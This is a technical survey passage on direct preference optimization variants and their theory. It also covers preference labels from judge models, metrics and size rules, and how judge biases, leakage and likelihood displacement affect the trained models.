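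The losses achieved similar peak quality at similar KL divergences. They differed mainly in their best value of $\beta$, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and closer to 10 for most others. In a second comparison, in which the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses were also roughly equal once $\beta$ was well chosen. Six of the ten researchers had helped develop IPO, so they had no obvious reason to understate its advantages.

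A finite target margin is also a weaker safeguard than a KL penalty, because the squared loss restrains the margin only on answers in the dataset, while a KL penalty applies to the answers the policy produces. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the squared loss and the KL penalty moved together while the policy stayed near the reference model, but less closely at small $\beta$, when the policy had moved further away.

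These experiments kept the reference model and used the same $h$ for every loss. The next methods also change what goes into the loss.

### SLiC-HF: a hinge loss without a reference model

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, train on

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)$$

where $y_s$ is an example of a good answer, either written by a person or chosen from the model's own candidates. The first term compares the policy's log-probabilities directly, without dividing by those of a reference model. SLiC-HF thus gives up the implicit reward and the KL penalty. The second term, ordinary supervised training, has to keep the policy close to its starting point. This saves the memory for a second copy of the model.

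Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient of the first term once the preferred answer is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the rejected one. This threshold is the same whether the preference is slight or strong.

"SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" reports results for a 770-million-parameter model trained to summarize forum posts. Before preference training, a separate ranking model, trained on human comparisons, ranked the model's summaries above human-written ones 45.0% of the time. Further supervised training on the best of eight candidate summaries raised this to 65.4%, and SLiC-HF reached 85.5% when $y_s$ was also the best of eight candidates. The ranking model had also labeled SLiC-HF's training pairs, so these figures favor SLiC-HF.

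Human raters confirmed the improvement. Shown four summaries for each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, compared with 13% for the human-written one and 5% for each of the two supervised models. In another test, SLiC-HF won 66% of comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF, but its summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33. At equal length, the two models did about equally well.

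Training directly on the human-labeled pairs, whose summaries came from other models, was less stable. The loss fell as expected, but the trained model's summaries kept getting longer. Training converged reliably when the pairs consisted of the model's own candidates. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the instability came from training on summaries unlike the model's own.

### ODPO: a margin that depends on the score gap

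Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the reference model and the logistic function but subtract an offset:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h_\theta - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha \log\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The justification for the offset is a model of noisy rewards. If each answer's reward has Gumbel noise, the probability that $y_w$ scores higher is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and the probability that it scores higher by more than $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\beta h - \Delta)$.

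This derivation has a gap because a preference label doesn't record whether an answer won by more than $\Delta$. ODPO therefore maximizes the probability of an event that the data don't record, and $\sigma(\beta h)$ no longer estimates the preference rate. If 75% of raters prefer an answer, the loss is lowest at $\beta h = 1.10$ without an offset and at 1.78 with an offset of 1. Regression on score gaps gives the margin a fixed target, but ODPO's loss keeps falling after the margin passes the offset, so $h$ still diverges if every label favors the same answer.

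With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, the loss simplifies to

$$\log\big(1 + g\, e^{-\beta h_\theta}\big)$$

where $g$ is the score gap. The logarithm makes the offset negative for gaps below 1, so ODPO doesn't require a lead on such pairs. Its main effect is to change their weight. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of one half, while ODPO gives it $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2.

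Amini and colleagues first trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They ran DPO and ODPO with many values of $\beta$ and picked out the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of the best runs with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a test on toxic language, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to ODPO.

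The advantage was smaller on summaries that people had scored from 1 to 7. ODPO's summaries beat DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five levels of randomness in the output. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

### SimPO and ORPO: no reference model and averaged probabilities

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO in 2024. It combines a fixed target margin $\gamma$ with log-probabilities averaged over the length of each answer:

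$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. SimPO departs from the derivation in three places. First, it has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty, so the learning rate and stopping point have to limit how far the policy moves. Second, the averaged log-probability is not the logarithm of a probability distribution over answers. Third, the margin $\gamma$ has the same effect as ODPO's offset, so the loss no longer corresponds to the likelihood of the label.

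Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can reverse which answer the policy seems to favor. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and another has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. The shorter answer is far more likely as a whole, with a total of −60 against −100, but the longer one has the higher average.

In Matrenok and colleagues' comparison, SimPO matched or beat DPO in every chat test but did clearly worse on programming problems. Because SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the target margin contributes to these results.

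ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, also drops the reference model. It adds a preference term to supervised training on the preferred answer, so a single run does both supervised and preference training. The preference term is $-\log \sigma$ of the difference between the two answers' log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Without the averaging, $P$ would be the probability of the whole answer, which is so close to zero that $1-P$ is practically 1, and the log-odds would nearly equal the log-probability.

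ORPO has no target margin, but it drops the policy-to-reference ratio and therefore the implicit reward. As in SLiC-HF, supervised training replaces the KL penalty.

### A defense from choice theory

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DPO Unchained* that losses like these can have a sound basis without Bradley-Terry. The paper generalizes each part of DPO's derivation.

First, they replace the KL penalty with any Bregman divergence, a class of distance-like measures that includes KL. The constant that depends only on the prompt still cancels. Second, they replace Bradley-Terry with a more general rule,

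$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)\big), \qquad F(z) + F(-z) \le 1$$

where $F$ is any strictly increasing function that meets the condition. The two probabilities can sum to less than one because raters may decline to choose.

They prove that this rule follows from several assumptions about raters. The main one is that preference strengths combine consistently. If A beats B at least as clearly as D beats E, and B beats C at least as clearly as E beats F, then A must beat C at least as clearly as D beats F. This assumption is weaker than Bradley-Terry but implies a single score for each answer. The raters in the earlier example violate it because they prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, but A to C only 55% of the time.

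The main theorem concerns *proper* losses, for which the best prediction is the true probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that any loss that strictly decreases in $h$, convex or not, can form part of a proper loss together with any such function $F$. They conclude that developers can choose a loss without committing to a model of human choice.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training recovers the raters' preferences. A proper loss has one formula for when the first answer wins and another for when the second wins. The theorem constructs the second formula to fit the first, but DPO-style training applies the first formula to both outcomes. For example, with the exponential loss and the logistic function as $F$, if 75% of raters prefer an answer, training settles at $\beta h = \frac12 \log 3$, which $F$ converts to a predicted rate of 63%.

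Zhou and colleagues also cover target margins, provided that $\gamma$ isn't negative. In their framework, a margin means that some raters decline to choose. With $\gamma = 1$ and two equally good answers, 27% of raters would pick each answer and 46% would pick neither. Developers usually train on datasets that force raters to choose, so this interpretation doesn't match their data.

Length averaging also fits, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is the single probability closest to all of them in KL divergence. But the general formula still contains the reference model, and those terms cancel from SimPO's loss only if the reference model gives every token the same probability.

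The theorem excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond its target. This rise gives IPO a finite margin when all raters agree. Every loss the theorem covers keeps falling as $h$ grows, so none solves the problem of deterministic preferences.

In a small illustrative experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each of three nonconvex losses. The resulting models won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons with a model trained on the exponential loss. They didn't compare any of these models with DPO.

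### Do margins guarantee a correct ranking?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a low loss guarantees a low *ranking error*, the share of pairs in which the model scores the rejected answer higher. Their first theorem shows that it does not for certain classes of models. Suppose the class includes a model that scores all answers equally, and that for some pairs every model in the class gives the two answers nearly the same score. On such a pair, the equal-scoring model has almost the lowest possible loss but does not rank the answers.

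Mohri and Zhong say that neural networks meet this condition because they are continuous. But the condition sets one limit for all models in the class, which doesn't follow from each model being continuous. If some model orders a pair correctly and its scores can grow without limit, so can the gap. Mohri and Zhong later assume unlimited scores themselves when they explain why margins work well for large language models.

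Their positive result uses the loss $\Phi(\text{score gap} - \gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. Leaving out terms that vanish for sufficiently flexible models, they prove that

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)} + \mathcal{A}_\gamma$$

The proof uses the fact that every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$. The number of such pairs is therefore at most the total loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$. The term $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$ accounts for the loss that remains even for the best model in the class.

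The theorem doesn't establish Mohri and Zhong's conclusion that a margin is necessary, because the same proof works for a margin of zero, with $\Phi(0) = \log 2$ for the logistic loss. The margin also doesn't help with the pairs in the negative theorem. If no model can separate the two answers, $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$ is close to 1, and the bound puts no useful limit on the ranking error.

They extend the bound to margins that differ between pairs and propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two answers:

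$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta - \tau\, d(y_w, y_l)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure, such as one based on text embeddings, and $\tau$ sets its scale. The motivation is reasonable, since a large fixed margin would force the model to separate answers that mean the same thing. However, the extended theorem applies to a loss that divides each pair's term by that pair's value of $\Phi(-\tau d)$, and SA-DPO's formula omits this division.

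In one experiment on 100 pairs of nearly identical answers, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of 6.3. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO's relaxed margin. But plain DPO has no target margin to relax, and the two formulas are the same for identical answers. A relaxed margin should also lead to a smaller separation between the answers, but SA-DPO ended with a much larger one.

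A second experiment compared losses at a fixed margin of 1 on human-labeled dialogues. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic version of the hinge loss. Their theory predicts this order for models whose scores have an upper limit, because a steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily. But 99.7% is implausibly high for unseen human judgments. Zhao and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter ranking model reached 73% on held-out comparisons of summaries. The experiment probably measured how well models trained with each loss fit their training labels, including the wrong ones.

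The results on larger preference datasets are more informative. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 7B on DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller collection of preference pairs, with five runs per method. The table shows ranking accuracy on test pairs, in percent.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar answers | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, similar answers | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
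| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, dissimilar answers | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar answers | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO is ahead in every row. It leads DPO by 11 points on the most ambiguous pairs and by 1.8 to 2.4 points in the other rows. An automatic judge also preferred its answers to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. The large gain on ambiguous pairs is hard to attribute to the margin, because SA-DPO's loss differs least from DPO's when the two answers are alike. If the gain is real, it must come mainly from what the model learned on other pairs.

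## Preferences labelled by models, metrics and rules

Many DPO datasets contain no human comparisons. UltraFeedback's scores, for example, come from GPT-4. Automated labels are cheap, but DPO's derivation treats each label as the choice of a rater drawn from a population, and this assumption doesn't hold when a single model or rule produces all the labels.

### What probability a label carries

Developers nearly always generate candidate answers to a prompt with one or more models, rank them with a model, metric or rule, keep a winner and a loser, and train on the pair with DPO. For Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, GPT-4o scored the answers to 271,000 prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this scoring cost about $10,000.

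The labeller can be a *judge model*, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. It can also be a *quality metric*, such as a network that predicts how good a translation is, or a *correctness check*, which runs tests or compares the result with a known solution. Finally, it can be a *rule* that needs no judgment, such as preferring an edited translation to the original or a larger model's answer to a smaller model's.

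A fixed judge at zero temperature always returns the same verdict on the same pair, so the preference is deterministic and $h$ has no finite optimum. At a higher temperature the verdicts vary, but the variation reflects the judge's randomness, not how many people would disagree. Metrics and correctness checks are also deterministic. A correctness check also gives no label when both answers pass, and if its tests miss a certain bug, every program with that bug passes every time.

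The size rule is different. If each model's answer is an independent random sample, Pukdee and colleagues' result on separately drawn winners and losers applies, and the labels fit Bradley-Terry with the reward $\log(p_L/p_S)$, where $p_L$ is the larger model's distribution and $p_S$ the smaller one's. But the probability concerns authorship. It is the chance that the larger model wrote the first text, given that each model wrote one of the two. Inserting the reward into the closed-form optimum gives

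$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_L(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anything that distinguishes the two models counts as reward, whether it is better arithmetic or more bullet points.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose a labeller reverses each label at random with probability $\varepsilon$. If raters prefer an answer at a rate $p$, the observed rate is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this is 0.74, so the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the policy still favors the right answer. A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can undo the damage with the loss

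$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded order. Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on the correct label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, point out that rDPO, a method of this kind, needs the noise rate in advance.

A consistent bias doesn't average out. Suppose a judge follows Bradley-Terry but adds 0.5 to the reward for every 100 tokens of length. Between two equally good answers that differ by 100 tokens, it picks the longer one 62% of the time. These labels fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, so no one can tell from them that length wasn't supposed to matter, and a better fit or more data only makes the estimate of the biased reward more precise. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the longer answer by $e^5$, or about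 148.

Developers often keep the best and the worst of many candidates, which makes the winner more likely to have the more favorable scoring error. If each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, the winner of two candidates has the more favorable error in 75% of pairs. This rises to about 89% with the best and worst of four candidates and to nearly 99% with sixteen. The same figures hold for true quality, so the labels also become more accurate. The network can learn little from errors that are different for every answer, but it can learn errors that come from length or formatting as easily as it learns quality.

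### How judge bias reaches the trained model

*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown. Four of the five clearly favored markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers hardly mattered. A developer could cancel an order effect by showing each pair in both orders, but no similar method cancels a preference for formatting.

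Judge models also favor answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compares how strongly a judge favors these answers with how strongly humans and six unrelated judges do. In most judge-generator pairs, the judge favors them more.

DPO learned such biases from the preference data in every setting and with every model tested in *BA-DPO* (2026). In one test, the reference model signed its texts equally often with names from each of several groups, so any imbalance after training must have come from the preference stage. A corrected loss, also called BA-DPO, removed most of the bias without moving the policy further from the reference model than DPO does. R-DPO, an older correction for length, made the policy collapse on the same data at its published strength, and the researchers had to reduce that strength to a quarter.

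If the evaluation uses a related judge, the bias can look like progress. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of student models, each on data from a different teacher model, and had both teachers compare the students. Its score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both. A score of 20% would mean, for example, a win rate of 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other.

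The student models first trained on 30,000 answers from their teacher. For Mistral 7B, the leakage score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers, 16.4% with Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. Leakage therefore depends on how much the judges' preferences differ, and in these tests it appeared only in pairs that included Gemini.

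With DPO, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to pairwise training, which they say causes less memorization. But the DPO students first trained on human-written answers, and then on the teacher's choice between two sampled answers per prompt, so they never trained to imitate the teacher's text. Each choice carries one bit of information about the teacher's preferences, much less than a full answer would reveal about its style. The smaller leakage may therefore be due more to the data than to the loss.

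Style explains part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralize their style, a leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time.

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the same model is both judge and student. It generates candidates, ranks them and trains on the pairs with DPO, and the improved model repeats the process. Between the first and third models in their series, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 roughly doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference model, a constant bias compounds, so the factor of 148 for an extra 100 tokens becomes 22,000 after two rounds.

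### Edited translations as preferences

Professional translators often correct a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) treats each correction as a preference for the edited text over the original. The editor has decided that the original needed changing, so nobody has to compare two translations, a task on which human raters often disagree.

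These labels always favor the edit, so Berger and colleagues chose IPO, whose target margin is finite. They trained TowerBase, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. More than half of the Russian translations had needed no correction. In those pairs the two texts are identical, so $h$ is zero for every policy and the pairs provide no training signal for IPO.

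The table shows two automatic metrics that don't use a reference translation. Higher is better for XCOMET-XXL and lower is better for MetricX.

| Training | German, XCOMET-XXL | Russian, XCOMET-XXL | German, MetricX | Russian, MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 | 1.42 | 8.16 |
| Supervised, on the edits | 97.01 | 93.55 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| IPO only | 97.18 | 72.90 | 0.95 | 5.33 |
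| Supervised, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Supervised, then IPO with a supervised term | 97.57 | 94.76 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

IPO alone did poorly in Russian because the untrained model often translated the instruction instead of the text, and a preference between two translations doesn't teach a model what the task is. After supervised training, IPO improved the results further in both languages.

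The best models score higher than the human edits, which reach 97.01 in German and 93.78 in Russian on XCOMET-XXL. The models may have learned to avoid typical machine errors more thoroughly than the editors did, or they may have moved toward whatever the metric rewards. The second possibility is called *metric interference*, which arises when a metric both influences training and measures the result. Berger and colleagues used XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, to decide when to stop training. Preference training also does better on MetricX, which was not used this way, so interference is less likely to explain the whole gain. But scores on metrics that count overlapping words and characters got worse, and no human raters settled the disagreement.

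The risk is greater when a metric also supplies the labels. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used XCOMET and a similar metric to choose the preferred translations. Any consistent error in the metric then enters the labels, and an evaluation with the same metric counts that error as an improvement.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues tested the size rule on a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. Their best dataset pairs answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as good as the model they trained, with answers from the much weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even if both answers are worse than its own.

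| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 |
| Same answers, labels from GPT-4o | 62.9 | 40.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 |

The pairs labelled by the size rule worked as well as the original data, whose answers came largely from much stronger models. GPT-4o's labels differed from the rule's on 19.5% of the pairs, but using them instead changed the average score by only half a point.

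Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback so that only answers from models weaker than Llama 3 remained. Supervised training on the preferred answers lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

In a smaller experiment that isolates the mechanism, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81, and in some answers nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversing the preference reduced the count to 1.1. The data contain no answers with more than three headings, so they don't determine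 how the policy should treat such answers, and it continued the trend. DPO can spread better reasoning beyond the training answers in the same way, but it can also spread unwanted habits.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that benchmark scores rose as the quality gap within a pair grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than it was before training.

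They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The ideal classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a model's accuracy depends on the angle between its own direction and the ideal one. With $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ as the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, training on the teachers' labels improves the student if

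$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap between the student's errors and the difference of the teachers' errors})$$

In a high-dimensional space, random errors are almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero and nearly any two unequal teachers will work. But real models are trained on similar text and often on each other's outputs, so their errors are not random.

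The theorem also explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. If the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. If training never stops, accuracy falls toward 57%, below both teachers. The gains on language benchmarks were much larger than 0.2 points, so something beyond this model must contribute.

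### The size rule in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the rule to 200,000 prompts for its reasoning version, with answers from Qwen3 32B as winners and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as losers. On a subset of benchmarks, a development model with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 before this stage. Supervised training on the winners lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9.

The developers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. Their own figures make this doubtful, since Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks and scores higher than the development model on every one. The result still shows that training on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses can help even when imitating the preferred ones hurts, but it doesn't show that two weak models can improve a stronger one.

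For the version without long reasoning, they compared labellers directly.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older data from Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| New answers, GPT judge | 55.4 |
| – with answers from weak models added | 56.3 |
| – and the lowest-scoring answer as loser | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT judge | 60.4 |

A better judge and better generators did not improve results at first, probably because all the candidates were good and the pairs had little contrast. Using worse rejected responses helped. Combining preferences from the judge and a size rule helped most, perhaps because the two make different mistakes.

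The recipe doesn't automatically work for other models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applied DPO with Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks. DPO at first lowered the model's accuracy. It helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between subnetworks, so the training setup caused the drop, not the labels.

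### When style gives the label away

The size rule failed in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a dataset made for Olmo 2, in which the answers came from many models and the labels from a judge. For each new dataset, they kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised Olmo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

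Their explanation is that a fixed pair of generators makes style a reliable clue to the label. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the winners and $p_r$ of the losers, a guesser who sees only this feature identifies the winner with accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Shares of 90% and 50% give 70%. If lists are unrelated to everything else in the answer, the formula for the optimal policy implies that DPO multiplies the odds of a list by 9 at $\beta = 1$ and by 3.5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

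With Qwen and Gemma generators, the larger model's answer was longer in more than 80% of pairs. The Olmo generators showed no such length difference, but their answers could still differ in formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier only on the formatting features of answers to math problems. It scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one generator pair and 100% of the time for another.

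To weaken the clue, they sampled answers from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark performance, and labelled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. This improved the average gain for three of four students, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B, but the gain remained well below that from the judged data. Diversity may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the change also replaced the size rule with a ranking based partly on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the largest gains were on IFEval.

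These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised the average score of Olmo 2 7B by 5.0 points with a single pair of Qwen models. Student size could explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues found the strongest leakage in their smallest students and suspect that small models mainly learn frequent surface features. But Curci and colleagues also saw little or no benefit in students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the disagreement is unresolved.

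### Repairs

*Soft labels* replace the hard label with a probability $q$, such as the share of a panel of judges who prefer the first answer. The loss then weights the two possible orders by $q$ and $1-q$, so the margin that minimizes it is finite unless the judges are unanimous. Soft labels don't remove biases that the judges share. A panel helps when its members make independent mistakes, but *Judging the Judges* found the same preference for markdown in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

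RE-PO estimates which labels are wrong. Cao and colleagues give each annotator a reliability $\eta$ and compute the probability that a label is correct as

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

where $p$ is the policy's own prediction for the recorded order. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the policy gives the recorded order a probability of 10%, then $w$ is 0.31, and training mostly treats the label as reversed. The annotator's reliability is then updated toward the average $w$ of their labels. Cao and colleagues added this to DPO, IPO, SimPO and a fourth loss, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 generally improved, by up to 7.0 points.

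RE-PO provably recovers the true reliabilities if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences. This condition fails with a single biased judge. If the judge nearly always picks the longer answer, the policy learns to predict that, and the rare pairs in which a shorter answer won look like mistakes. RE-PO would then reduce the weight of these pairs, even though they contradict the bias.

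*Filtering* removes pairs instead. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024), the current policy answers every prompt before each epoch, and a reward model discards the pair if the new answer scores higher than the preferred one. This is meant to keep DPO from raising the probability of poor answers. The method beat ordinary DPO on data of mixed quality in tests with small models. But it discards pairs whose preferred answer is worse than the model's own, and Geng and colleagues' students learned from such pairs. Both findings can hold if these pairs help when the preferred answer is somewhat worse than the model's own, but not when it is much worse. Geng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the gain was smaller when the preferred answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which scores 11 points lower than the student on average.

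Simpler measures work for a known bias. Olmo 3's developers limited the length difference between the winner and loser in their chat data to 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on math, but it ended up better after the reinforcement learning stage. Li and colleagues tried to correct the judge. Asking it to be fair or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce its bias toward related models, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut their measure of this bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

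### Which property of the labels matters

Models trained on these labels do improve, so one can object that the labels' origin hardly matters. This is convincing for MATH, where problems have definite answers and a judge's taste can't explain Tülu 3's rise from 31.2 to 42.6. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on mathematical questions. The objection is weaker for AlpacaEval 2, where the same training raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1, because a language model decides which response wins.

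The success of delta learning suggests that the average difference between winners and losers, and how much of that difference is in quality, matter more than the accuracy of individual labels or the absolute quality of the winners, provided the winners aren't far worse than the student's own responses. The size rule can mislabel a fifth of the pairs and still work if the larger model is better on average. But it can fail even when the quality gap is clear, if formatting predicts the label more easily than quality does.

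Training statistics don't show which case applies. In Curci and colleagues' runs, students learned to order the two-model pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged pairs, yet did worse on the benchmarks. A classifier that sees only length and formatting is a better check, and a developer can run it before training.

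## Why preferred answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of 0.20 each, and training changes these to 0.10 and 0.01. The log-ratio margin $h$ has risen from 0 to $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and at $\beta = 1$ the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10. But the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and 0.29 of probability has moved to answers outside this pair.

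Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define *likelihood displacement* as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

A drop in a preferred answer's probability matters mainly because similar answers depend on the same weights and tend to become less likely too. The drop hardly matters for the answer itself, since any particular 100-token answer is already very improbable.

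### Two gradients on shared weights

A DPO step can make the preferred answer less likely because answers share the network's weights, so an update that lowers the rejected answer's probability can also lower the preferred answer's. If every answer had its own adjustable score and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, a step on one pair would always make the preferred answer more likely, because it would raise that answer's score and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount.

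Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is the learning rate times the pair's weight. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, then $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 1.2. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by $0.2c$ and the rejected one's by $2.8c$, so the margin still grows.

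Two gradients of equal length can't make the preferred answer less likely, because their dot product never exceeds their squared length. To this approximation, training on a pair makes its own preferred answer less likely only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. If the preferred answer's gradient is longer, both answers can become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected answer is dangerous.

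DPO is more likely to lower the probability of preferred answers if the model has already trained on them. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, so a token that already has probability 0.96 contributes little to the update. This may explain why, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred solutions to GSM8K math problems, especially when the model had first trained on them.

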